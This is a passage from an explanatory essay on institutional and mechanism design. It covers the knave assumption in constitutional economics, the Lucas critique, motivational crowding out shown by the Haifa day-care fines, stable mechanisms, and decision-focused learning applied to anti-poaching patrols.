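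Brennan and Buchanan were arguing against the "benevolent despot" model, in which an economist identifies a market failure and assumes that a government will correct it. Their argument works well against that assumption. As they admit, it doesn't establish which model to use, and a population that is half selfish and half public-spirited satisfies it as well as one made up of homo economicus. Kornhauser adds that the choice of model can determine which institution comes out better. Suppose that institution A is better than B if people are selfish, and B is better if they are altruistic. Using one model for both institutions makes the comparison fair but doesn't show which result to believe.

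He also disputes the principle itself, because different institutions attract different people, as the Franciscans and the Jesuits do. A civil service filled by patronage will have different officials from one filled by competitive appointment. Brennan and Buchanan allow behaviour to differ between institutions, as long as the difference is derived from the rules rather than assumed. So a designer can keep to symmetry by using one description of the whole population and working out who would join each institution, but can't assume that both will have the same mix of people.

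Farrant and Paganelli complain instead that Buchanan dropped symmetry where it mattered most. He wanted constitutional rules to restrain selfish officials, but somebody has to write and enforce those rules, and they argue that he tacitly assumed selfless people would do it. In their view, this puts him closer to Richard Musgrave, an economist who trusted public-spirited governments to correct markets, than to Hume.

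Buchanan argued that self-interested people would write fair rules if the rules were general and meant to last, because they wouldn't know what positions they would occupy in the future. Kornhauser thinks this may hold in an ideal theory but not at real conventions, where the delegates know what positions they occupy. For example, the small states and the slave states both had an interest in a second chamber of the American Congress with seats unrelated to population, and the constitution provided one. Buchanan's argument also doesn't help with enforcement, since officials who apply a rule know how it affects them.

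### Writing the contract for a rogue

A second argument for pessimism is that rules are meant to deal with bad behaviour. Suppose Anna is hiring a builder and must pay a large sum in advance. She asks about his reputation and would not hire him if she thought him likely to cheat. Yet when her lawyer drafts the contract, they both treat him as someone who will defraud her whenever he can, because that is the situation the contract is for. Brennan and Buchanan think the same holds for constitutions, because it would be pointless to assume that people already cooperate when testing whether a set of rules can turn conflict into cooperation.

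They make a similar point about Adam Smith's butcher. He may be fond of his customers, but the market gets them their dinner whether he is or not, so an economist studying what the market contributes can leave his kindness out of the model.

This argument is convincing about what to put in a contract, but we can't use it to decide whether to have one. Suppose a lawyer charges 500 for a contract that would stop a rogue builder from running off with a 40,000 advance. If one builder in fifty is a rogue, the contract prevents an expected loss of 800 and is worth the fee. If one in a hundred is, the expected loss is 400 and Anna shouldn't buy the contract. The lawyer would draft the same document in both cases. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the decision to draw up a contract depends on its cost, and that the facts about people's motives determine how much the whole constitutional exercise matters.

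Drafting and deciding are also harder to keep separate when a clause affects honest people. A clause that forbids any departure from the plans without written consent stops a rogue from using cheaper timber, but it also stops a good builder from correcting the architect's mistake on the spot. Whether to include it depends on how common each kind of builder is, so for each clause like this, the lawyer has to consider facts that could previously be set aside.

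### Selfish minorities and people who seek power

Brennan and Buchanan take their next argument from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, the righteous would have to suspect everyone because they couldn't tell who was wicked. They compare the argument to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, and illustrate it with a game.

Suppose two strangers can each cooperate or defect. Both earn 30 dollars if they cooperate and 20 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 31. Suppose also that most people are mildly altruistic and value each dollar the other person receives at ten cents. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 33 to an altruist, against 31 for defecting, while cooperating with a defector is worth 3.1, against 22 for defecting. Because cooperating gains him 2 if the other person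 cooperates and loses him 18.9 if the other defects, he will cooperate only if he is at least about 90 percent sure that the other will too. If 85 percent of people are altruists of this kind and the rest are selfish, everyone defects.

The risk that at least one person defects grows with the size of the group. If a project needs ten partners and each is 90 percent likely to cooperate, the chance that all ten will is about 35 percent. Brennan and Buchanan add that people who would otherwise have cooperated may stop when they see a defector doing well, because they want their fair share.

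Kornhauser objects that they never explain how selfish behaviour drives out the rest. The game does supply an explanation, since the altruists defect only to protect themselves and nobody's motives change. His stronger objection is that the result depends on the details. In simple models of repeated dealings, cooperative behaviour can survive among selfish people and sometimes drive selfishness out. He also cites work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on markets, where one would most expect greed to win. In some of their models, firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually, while some firms that do not maximise profit have a chance of lasting forever.

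Designers who take the game as a reason to assume homo economicus risk rejecting a valuable reform, even if the model predicts behaviour perfectly under the existing rules. In the society of 85 percent altruists, everyone defects, as the model predicts. Suppose somebody proposes a public register that would reliably show who is selfish. Under homo economicus the register is worthless, since selfish people defect in a single meeting whatever they know about each other. But with the register, altruists would recognise and cooperate with one another, which would happen in 72 percent of meetings (0.85 × 0.85) and raise average earnings by about 7 dollars per person.

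The remaining argument concerns who gets power. If a government auctions a monopoly, the highest bidder will probably be the company that means to exploit it most fully. Brennan and Buchanan suggest that political office tends to go to those who value power most, and that these people's plans differ from what ordinary citizens want. This kind of selection can be very strong. If half of all companies would exploit a monopoly fully and five companies bid, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one bidder is an exploiter and that an exploiter therefore wins.

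Of all Brennan and Buchanan's arguments, this one comes closest to justifying homo economicus, but it does so on grounds of accuracy. If it is right, a designer who studies the general population is studying the wrong people, and the best-fitting model of those who win office would already be harsh. How harsh depends on how they are selected. If the government chose among the five bidders by lot, the chance of an exploiter would fall back to 50 percent, and elections, examinations and appointments by committee would each select differently. People who badly want power also may not be selfish in the ordinary sense. Brennan and Buchanan say such people's personal projects may be "moral or otherwise", and a constitution that relies on money to keep officials in line won't restrain a zealot who can't be bribed.

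The economist Peter Boettke, in Liberty Matters' *The Political Economist of His and Our Age*, raises the possibility that holding public office improves people. He credits the idea to Brennan's later work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who accepted that power may corrupt but thought that responsibility may also ennoble. If so, people could behave better in office than they did as candidates.

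### What pessimistic rules cost

In the ferry example, public-spirited companies cause no loss, so they lose nothing under a strict rule except its cost. In politics, strict rules often prevent good conduct as well as bad. Brennan and Buchanan discuss a proposal from the early 1980s to amend the American constitution to require a balanced budget. The amendment would have stopped politicians from running up debts to please voters, but it might also have stopped far-sighted ones from steadying the economy in a recession. They concede that homo economicus "is not innocent" here, because it biases the choice towards giving officials less discretion.

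A little algebra shows how. Let *q* be the share of officials who would misuse their discretion, *k* the harm each would do, *b* the good that each of the others would do with it, and *c* the cost of running the rule. If the rule prevents all of both, it is worth having when

q · k > (1 − q) · b + c

With *q* at one half and *c* at 0.3k, the rule is worthwhile as long as *b* is less than 0.4k. A designer who assumes homo economicus sets *q* to 1, which removes *b* from the calculation, so the designer ignores the good that the rule prevents, however large it is.

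Farrant and Paganelli compare rules written for knaves with rules written for angels. Rules for knaves do no harm if people are knaves, but if people are angels, the rules are either unnecessary or cause some loss of efficiency. Rules for angels give the best outcome of all if people are angels and a very bad one if they are knaves. Writing rules for angels when people are knaves is often the larger mistake, as defenders of the maxim can point out, but this depends on the sizes of *k* and *b*, which vary from one rule to another. Strict rules can also weaken the public spirit that made them unnecessary.

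Rules for knaves can be worse than superfluous, because an institution that works with selfish people may work less well with better ones. In one of Kornhauser's examples, a kind butcher gives away meat or sells it too cheaply, so prices stop reflecting what it costs to produce. Kornhauser also describes a model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein of a panel of judges. If the judges care only about being on the winning side, no procedure can guarantee the best decision. If they care only about the right answer, the panel can settle into several patterns of voting, at least one of them poor. If they care about both, there is a procedure whose only stable pattern gives the best decision. A designer who wants to be safe against unknown motives therefore has to test an institution with good people too.

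Homo economicus is not the worst case. Kornhauser points out that people who want to hurt others would do more damage than selfish ones, and that erratic people probably would too. Brennan and Buchanan's own chapter includes a malicious man who spends a fifth of his income on harming a neighbour, doing a dollar of harm for each dollar he spends. The neighbour has no feelings about him but gains 20 cents for every dollar the man loses, and so has a reason to ruin him. A constitution that relies on people to pursue their own advantage gives poor protection against someone who will pay to do harm. A designer who wanted to prepare for the worst would have to plan for such a man, and few people would accept the restrictions this required.

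The model gives no usable answer for some designs. Brennan and Buchanan admit that it has trouble explaining why people vote in large elections, since one vote almost never decides anything. A designer of an electoral system who took the model literally would expect empty polling stations. Kornhauser adds that even when selfish people vote, the theory is generally consistent with almost any result, so designers do better to look at how voting systems have worked elsewhere.

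The ferry calculation also depends on losses accelerating as behaviour gets worse. Brennan and Buchanan derive this from demand curves that slope downwards, and it is a reasonable assumption about monopoly, but it can fail elsewhere. The library's losses are proportional to the number of books that borrowers keep, so the librarian can use the average share without correction. Losses can also grow more slowly as behaviour gets worse. Suppose a charity's donors leave at the first sign of theft, so that a treasurer who takes a quarter of the money does half as much damage as one who takes all of it (the loss is k√x, where *x* is the share taken). If half of such treasurers take everything and half take nothing, the true average loss is 0.5k, but a designer who assumes the average treasurer will estimate 0.71k and spend too much on auditors. To get the right estimate, the designer should assume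 a treasurer with an *x* of 0.25, who is more honest than the average.

### Later critics and defenders

Kornhauser reports that in *Democratic Devices and Desires* (2000), written with Alan Hamlin, Brennan rejected the position he had defended with Buchanan.

Kogelmann (2015) makes the most sweeping criticism in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*. He examines four defences of homo economicus in constitutional economics, which he calls the symmetry, enterprise, increasing costs and crowding out arguments, and concludes that all of them fail. He says economists in this tradition are therefore not justified in using the model until somebody finds a new argument for it. The increasing costs argument is the one about accelerating losses, and the arithmetic above partly supports him, because it leads to homo economicus only if everyone is already selfish. But it still leads to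 a model more cynical than the average one whenever losses accelerate and people differ. A designer who gave up homo economicus because of Kogelmann's paper and went back to the best-fitting single person would make the mistake that Brennan and Buchanan correctly identified.

Dennis Mueller, another economist of constitutions, offered a different defence in 1996. He argued that people may not always act rationally, but they would presumably want to live under the institutions they would choose if they did. Kornhauser replies that this doesn't follow, because people who know they make mistakes have reason to want institutions that allow for those mistakes, and even a perfectly rational adviser would recommend such institutions.

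*Constitutional Design and Politics-as-Exchange* (Vanberg 2018) is a later defence of homo economicus as a methodological assumption, and cites neither Kogelmann nor Kornhauser. Georg Vanberg presents public choice as an optimistic search for reforms that would benefit all citizens. He draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that constitutional government must assume that holders of power will abuse it, because free institutions exist to guard against that tendency. He also compares the assumption to Karl Popper's advice that social scientists should keep their account of people simple and concentrate on analysing the situation people face. This argument is close to the one about the builder's contract and has the same limit. It gives designers a reason to examine what selfish people would do under a set of rules, but they still have to decide how much protection against selfish people the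 rules should provide.

A more modest version of Hume's maxim avoids most of these difficulties. If social arrangements would still work tolerably well if people were selfish, Martin (2026) writes, "that is a point in their favor". He does not claim that people are selfish, and notes that in many experiments the assumption of pure self-interest predicts behaviour very badly. On this version, the designer tests a design against the knave and other kinds of people. The city that pays for loft insulation would keep the "mostly selfish" column in its table, at a probability of 0.1, and choose spot checks. If it used only that column, it would check every claim.

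## Check whether the design will change how people behave

The three models of the insulation scheme treat each household's character as fixed. They assume that a household that is honest when nobody checks will be just as honest when the city checks everyone. But a new rule can change what people expect or what they care about, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old rule may be wrong about behaviour under the new one, however well it fitted.

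### Expectations formed under the old policy

Lucas supported his criticism of the forecasting models with cases in which a regularity held only because people expected the old policy to continue. The best-known case concerns inflation. In the models of his day, firms produced more when prices rose faster, and some economists concluded that a government could raise output permanently by raising inflation permanently.

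Lucas explained the regularity by supposing that sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises more than he expected, demand for his goods may have grown, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which is no reason at all. He cannot tell which, so he attributes part of the rise to each. Output then departs from its trend by

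y = θ · β · (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own goods, and θ is the share of an unexpected rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose β is 1, θ is one half, and inflation has averaged 2 percent for so long that everyone expects it. In years when inflation reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend. An economist who fits a line to these years will forecast well while the policy lasts. Now the government raises inflation to 6 percent permanently. The line predicts output 2 percent above trend, but once sellers expect 6 percent, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to trend. Another twenty years of data with inflation averaging 2 percent would have made the estimate more precise but no more useful to this government.

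The slope of the line depends on policy too. In Lucas's model, θ equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two start out equal and an erratic policy triples σ², θ falls from a half to a quarter. Because sellers have learned that a price rise usually means inflation, a surprise of the same size has half its former effect.

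Old data can also make a policy look too weak. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect business investment, using a method that treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often offer the credit temporarily, to get firms to invest during a slump, and a firm that expects the credit to end has a strong reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit which is typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method gives. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a more realistic delay would reduce the figure somewhat.

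His remedy was to model the decisions people face, including their forecasts of policy, and work out how their behaviour varies with the policy rule. This can work for rules that people know and understand. He thought no model could predict the response to a series of improvised measures, because no outside observer could tell how people would interpret them.

A change of policy doesn't make all old estimates useless at once. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, studied what happened after the Federal Reserve turned sharply against inflation in October 1979. He found that the change had little direct effect on the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A designer therefore has to ask whose expectations each estimate depends on.

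### Rules that change motives

In Lucas's examples, people's forecasts change but what they want stays the same. Rules written for selfish people may also make people more selfish, which is a more awkward possibility for defenders of the knave assumption. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) argued that laws which express distrust risk destroying citizens' and politicians' goodwill towards the state. Economists call this *crowding out*, and they call the opposite effect, where a rule strengthens public spirit, *crowding in*. Frey wanted a constitution that was strict enough to deter exploitation but still conveyed trust, and he thought that referendums and citizens' initiatives would help to maintain civic virtue.

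Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) directed the same objection at Brennan and Buchanan's argument from accelerating losses, which takes the mix of good and bad officials as given. A little arithmetic shows when the objection matters. Suppose a share *q* of officials are selfish, and a strict rule would prevent a share *s* of the harm they do but raise the proportion of selfish officials to *q′*. The rule reduces total harm only if

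q′ · (1 − s) < q

If 20 percent of officials are selfish and the rule stops 60 percent of abuses, it does some good as long as the selfish share stays below 50 percent. A rule that stopped every abuse would pass this test whatever its effect on motives, but few rules cover everything an official can do.

The evidence about whole constitutions is thin. Feld and Frey (2002), in *Trust Breeds Trust*, report that Swiss taxpayers are more willing to pay in cantons where citizens have stronger rights to take part in politics. That fits Frey's argument, but cantons whose citizens already trust one another may be more likely to grant such rights. *In defense of knavish constitutions* disputes Frey's argument, arguing that politics creates knaves under any constitution and that constitutions with guardrails cultivate virtue better than those without.

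Researchers can test smaller incentives, such as fines and bonuses, by experiment. The economist Samuel Bowles, who has done most to organise the results, distinguishes two effects of an incentive. The direct effect is a change in what an action costs, and the indirect effect is a change in how much people care about doing the right thing. Standard models include only the direct effect. Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found that indirect effects were common. Incentives more often weakened people's concern for doing the right thing (crowding out) than strengthened it (crowding in). In an earlier version of the review, they called crowding out a "preference-based analogue to the Lucas Critique".

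They give four mechanisms. An incentive may reveal something about the person who imposes it, as when an employer shows staff he doesn't trust them by installing a time clock. It may suggest what sort of situation people are in, as when a charge for missed appointments makes missing one seem like a purchase. It may offend people who dislike being controlled. Over time, it may also affect which preferences people acquire.

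Suppose the residents of a building each contribute 10 hours a year to its upkeep without being asked. A fine for failing to contribute, however small, offends them and reduces their contribution to 7 hours, but each unit of the fine then adds 2 hours.

| Fine | Hours predicted without the motive effect | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
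| 3 | 16 | 13 |

A model without the motive effect wrongly predicts that fines below 1.5 will increase hours. It correctly predicts that a fine of 2 will help, but it puts the gain at 4 hours instead of 1. Data from buildings that already have fines would not reveal the problem. Each extra unit of fine does add 2 hours in those buildings, so the model would fit perfectly while missing the drop from 10 to 7 hours when a fine is introduced.

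### The day-care fines

The most often cited experiment took place in Haifa in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded for twenty weeks how many parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In the seventeenth week, the centres abolished the fine without explanation.

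| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, rose in all six centres, and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they accept that a large enough fine would have kept parents punctual.

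In "A Fine Is a Price", Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for why more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine, and say that their data can't refute either. The first is that the fine changed the social norm. Before it, parents saw the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a kindness and took care not to abuse it. Afterwards, they saw her time as a service with a price, which they could buy as often as they liked. The second explanation doesn't require parents' motives to change. Their contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. In this explanation, the parents are entirely selfish and come late more often because they have learned that the owner is lenient.

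The second explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, because parents who had learned that the owner was lenient had no reason to forget it. To explain the same weeks by norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". A manager would want to know which account is right. If parents no longer fear a worse penalty, a credible threat to exclude persistent latecomers should make them punctual again. If they have come to see lateness as something they pay for, the manager may do better to explain the burden it puts on the teacher.

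A related experiment supports the idea that introducing money has an effect separate from the amount. Gneezy and Rustichini paid all their subjects 60 shekels to take part, then gave them fifty questions from an intelligence test. Some were offered nothing extra, and others could earn 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The people offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra.

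### Which findings held up

Later tests have confirmed the effect on motives more often than the perverse result. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some faced no penalty, some had to pay the partner a small fine, and some had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines made people who cared more about others less reliable and selfish people more reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the considerate people became more reliable. This supports the norm explanation, because they could no longer think of the fine as compensation for the person they had let down.

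Because the effects cancel out, a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that fines make no difference, and would make wrong predictions for any group with a different mix of people.

In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, as the town had hoped (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had involved parents in working out the scheme, and it presented the charge as a matter of respect for staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but without a comparison group they can't show which of them mattered, or how much lateness would have fallen anyway. Respondents to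 online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre also said that a fine would make them more punctual, but such answers are weaker evidence than parents' response to a real fine.

Controlling people can also change how they behave. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students as principal and agent. The agent had 120 points and could give any number to the principal, who received double. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum. When the minimum was 10, agents gave 17.5 points on average if it was imposed and 23 if it wasn't. A model that assumes agents are selfish predicts that they would give 10 points with the minimum and nothing without it, so a principal who relied on that model would impose the minimum and receive 35 points on average instead of 46. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported repeating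 the experiment four times with 476 students. Agents again responded to control by holding some points back, but usually too few to leave the principal worse off.

Bohnet, Frey and Huck found a pattern similar to the example of the fined residents. In their model and laboratory experiment, people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between.

A designer should therefore expect incentives to work less well on decent people than the selfish model predicts, but should not assume they will usually backfire. Even Frey, in a later survey, concluded only that crowding out can outweigh the direct effect in specific cases. The fifty experiments don't show how often ordinary fines backfire, because researchers looking for an effect tend to choose settings where they expect to find it.

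### Choosing the size of an incentive

Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles showed in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (2014) that the best incentive may be either smaller or larger once people's motives respond to it, so a designer who knows about crowding out should not always use weaker incentives.

Suppose now that each unit of a fine adds 2 hours directly but takes 1 away by weakening motives, so the net gain is 1. If each resident gives 10 hours without a fine and the building needs 14, a manager who ignores motives will set a fine of 2 and get only 12 hours, when the fine has to be 4. Suppose instead that there is no target, an extra hour is worth 1, and running a fine of size *f* costs f²/4. A manager who ignores motives will maximise 2f − f²/4 and choose a fine of 4, which brings in 4 extra hours and costs 4, for a net gain of zero. The best fine maximises f − f²/4,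 which gives a fine of 2 and a net gain of 1. Taking crowding out into account therefore doubles the fine the manager should set in the first case and halves it in the second.

When motives drop all at once, as in the earlier table, the manager mainly has to decide whether to have a fine at all. With running costs of f²/4, a fine of 4 leaves 11 after costs, compared with 10 with no fine. If running costs are twice as high, even the best fine leaves only 9, so the manager should not have one.

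The designer can also change what the incentive conveys. Bowles and Polania-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can reduce crowding out or even produce crowding in. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, a review of Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, Kranton (2019) accepts that policy should combine incentives with moral messages but adds that economists must first study local institutions. French parents who helped to design a charge might have taken the same charge as an insult if the town hall had simply posted it on the door.

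### What a pilot can reveal

None of these effects appears in records from before the change, so a designer usually learns more from a small trial of the new rule than from a better fit to the old data. But a poorly designed trial can mislead. In the first week of the Haifa fine, late pick-ups in the six centres with the fine averaged 6.5, down from 8, and a manager who stopped there would have judged the fine a success. But lateness had also fallen that week in the centres without a fine, and by the fourth week the six centres averaged more than 17. The trial needed both a comparison group and enough time for parents to learn how much lateness the centres would tolerate.

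People may also respond differently to a trial because they know it is temporary. In Lucas's tax credit example, firms would respond to a one-year trial by bringing forward investment they had planned for later, so the government would overestimate how much a permanent credit could increase investment.

Trials can also do lasting harm. If motives don't recover, abolishing a fine of 2 in the residents' building would leave contributions at 7 hours instead of the original 10. The Haifa centres recorded lateness for only four weeks after the fine ended, so nobody knows whether parents later became punctual again. A designer who suspects lasting harm has reason to start with few sites and try the mildest change in wording or procedure first.

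### Designs that produce their own evidence

A designer may change a design after learning from how it runs. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study which designs she would keep. They call a mechanism *stable* if it is the best available under at least one belief that fits the data it generates. A design chosen for the worst case can fail this test. For example, a seller may set a low price because she fears that hardly anyone will buy. If nearly everyone buys, she no longer has that reason to keep the price low.

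Many poor designs pass, however, because they generate so little data. Suppose customers' values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller who doesn't know this charges 0.2. 80 percent of customers buy, so she earns an average of 0.16 per customer. The best price is 0.5, which would earn 0.25. But her sales are also consistent with a market in which 80 percent of people value the product at exactly 0.2 and the rest at nothing. If she believes that, she will think 0.2 is the best price, and her sales at that price will give her no evidence otherwise. Every price in this market can be stable in the same way.

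Feng and Liu therefore add a stricter test. A mechanism is *robustly stable* if its designer would keep it after any sufficiently small leak of true information about the people it serves. If the seller learns how many customers have values just above 0.2, she sees that a price of 0.21 would still sell to 79 percent and bring in about 0.166. She raises the price, and the same reasoning applies at 0.21. Feng and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, a fixed price is robustly stable exactly when no small change in it would raise revenue. If revenue has a single peak, only the price that maximizes revenue is robustly stable, even though the seller never knew the distribution of values.

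If revenue has more than one peak, she can get stuck at a lower one. Suppose 70 of 100 customers are students, with values spread evenly between 20 and 30, and the other 30 are firms, with values between 80 and 100. At a price of 20, everyone buys and revenue is 2,000. Raising the price to 21 loses seven students and brings in 1,953, while lowering it to 19 brings in 1,900. Small experiments therefore give her no reason to move from 20. But at a price of 80, she would sell only to the firms and earn 2,400. She will discover this only if she tries a price far from 20 or gets information about the firms from somewhere else.

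To cover every kind of mechanism, Feng and Liu had to adapt the *revelation principle*, a standard tool that lets theorists replace any incentive-compatible mechanism with an equivalent one in which people report the truth. But a designer who received everyone's true report would learn the whole distribution, whereas a seller who posts a price learns only how many people value the product at that price or more. Feng and Liu therefore pair the truthful mechanism with a filter that hides whatever the original mechanism would not have revealed.

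Their theory also applies to the city that checks every insulation claim. If officials believe that most people are selfish, they have no reason to stop checking every claim, even if people are mostly honest, because the city's records cannot show whether residents are honest. Moving a few districts to spot checks would produce some evidence of residents' honesty.

Feng and Liu assume that running a mechanism doesn't change the people in it. If Frey is right, years of checking may have made residents less honest. The first districts to move to spot checks would then have more false claims than if they had moved before those years of checking. Officials could take this as proof that they had been right to distrust residents.

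## Fit and test the model by the results of its decisions

A city that switches a few districts to spot checks learns both how honest its residents are and how much spot checks earn, which is what it wanted a model to predict. Designers can use such results to compare models, by trying the design that each one leads to, or to fit a model, by choosing the parameters that lead to the best-performing design. Most work on this comes from operations research and computer science and concerns recurring decisions, such as where to send a patrol or which products to display.

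### Two ways to fit a model

Analysts usually fit a model for accuracy first and then choose the design that does best according to that model, a procedure Manski calls as-if optimization. In *decision-focused learning*, they can keep the same kind of model but choose its parameters for the payoff of the resulting design. The rest of this section calls a model fitted the first way accuracy-trained and one fitted the second way payoff-trained.

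The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two roads. One road always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a single number *x*. The driver should switch roads when *x* passes about 1. A least-squares fit follows the data well but puts the switch at 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong road whenever *x* is between 1 and 4. Another fit is much less accurate overall but puts the switch in the right place, so it leads to nearly the best decisions.

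To train a model on payoffs, the analyst starts with arbitrary parameters and has a computer predict how people would respond to each design. The computer finds the design with the highest predicted payoff, estimates that design's actual payoff, and adjusts the parameters slightly in whichever direction raises this estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops rising.

This adjustment is difficult because most small changes to an estimate don't affect the payoff. In the library example, every estimate above 2 percent for the share of books that borrowers keep leads to a deposit, so moving the estimate from 5 to 6 percent gives the same payoff. The payoff changes suddenly when the estimate crosses 2 percent. At most points, therefore, the computer can't work out from the payoff which way to move the estimate. Researchers usually replace the true payoff with a smoother substitute,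 called a surrogate loss, and much of the technical literature is about finding good ones.

Estimating a design's actual payoff can be harder still. The driver can look up the outcomes for both roads that day. But when people respond to the design, as borrowers may to a deposit, the records show payoffs only for designs already tried, and the analyst has to estimate the rest. A model trained on payoffs can be no better than these estimates.

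Sometimes an analyst can avoid the special training by predicting a different quantity. Suppose a baker pays 2 for each loaf and loses 10 whenever a customer finds the shelf empty, and that demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 loaves. The best forecast of demand, judged by squared error, is 50, but ordering 50 loaves costs an average of 225 a day. The best order is 80 loaves, which lowers the average cost to 180. Demand stays below 80 loaves on 80 percent of days, and this is the right percentage because (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. The baker can still use ordinary statistics but should forecast the 80th percentile of demand instead of the average. This may not work with several products, and Liu cites examples in which no single forecast leads to the best order.

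### Patrols against poachers

Park rangers can patrol only a small part of a park each day. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, studied how to plan patrols using records of where poachers have left snares. In their model, the rangers decide how likely they are to guard each site, and a poacher then chooses a site to attack. The rangers lose something if he attacks an unguarded site and nothing if he attacks a guarded one. The chance that he chooses site *i* is proportional to

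exp(w · pᵢ + φᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that rangers guard the site, φᵢ (phi) is how attractive the site is to poachers, and *w* is a negative number that measures how strongly patrols deter them. A neural network predicts φ from features of the site, which might include the number of animals and the distance to the edge of the park.

This formula lets the researchers estimate the payoff of patrols that nobody has tried. Suppose that *w* is −4, and that rangers have guarded site A half of the time and site B a quarter of the time. A has received 40 percent of the attacks and B 60 percent. The extra guarding has made A less attractive relative to B by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so if the rangers guarded both sites equally, A would be about 1.8 times as attractive as B and would receive 64 percent of the attacks. The same calculation works for any other patrol, but it depends on *w*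 being right and on patrols deterring poachers as the formula assumes. Rangers can learn *w* only by varying their patrols at the same sites.

Perrault and colleagues use a small example to show that a worse estimate can lead to a better patrol. One ranger has three sites to protect and cares equally about all of them. A fully rational poacher values the sites at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The best plan is to guard each of the first two sites half of the time and never guard the third. Each site is then worth 0.2 to the poacher, after allowing for the risk of meeting the ranger. The usual convention assumes that an indifferent poacher chooses what is best for the ranger, so he attacks one of the first two sites and succeeds half of the time.

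Suppose the rangers estimate the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This is wrong by 25 percent for the first two sites and by 100 percent for the third, but it leads to the same patrol as the true values. An estimate of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 has a squared error 25 times smaller, yet it leads the rangers to guard the third site 12 percent of the time and the others only 44 percent each. The poacher attacks one of the first two and succeeds 56 percent of the time.

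A small change in the poacher's values could change this result, because the patrol leaves him exactly indifferent among the three sites. If he valued the third site at 0.21 and the others at 0.395, he would attack the third site every time, and a patrol based on the estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would never stop him. So a large error in the estimate can be harmless, but the rangers need a way to tell whether it is.

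### Equal errors with unequal costs

Perrault and colleagues also proved theorems about a case with two sites and one ranger. The poacher values the sites at z₀ and z₁, where z₀ is at least as large as z₁ and they add up to 1. The ranger does best to guard each site with a probability equal to the ranger's estimate of its value to the poacher. If the estimate is wrong by ε (epsilon), the poacher attacks the site the ranger underestimated, because the ranger guards it too little. Only two estimates are wrong by exactly ε, one that is too high for z₀ and one that is too low, and any measure of squared error ranks them equally.

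Suppose the true values are 0.7 and 0.3, and the error is 0.1.

| Estimated values | Site attacked | Poacher's chance of success | Loss if the rangers value both sites at 1 | Loss if the rangers value them as the poacher does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (true) | indifferent | 30% at the better site | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | better site | 40% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | poorer site | 80% | 0.80 | 0.24 |

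If the rangers care equally about both sites, they should prefer to underestimate the better one, because the poacher then goes where they patrol most. Overestimating the better site does twice as much harm in this example, and (z₀ + ε)/(z₁ + ε) times as much in general. With an error of 0.05, this ratio is over 6 when the true values are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 1.2 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. Training on payoffs can therefore help more when the sites differ a lot.

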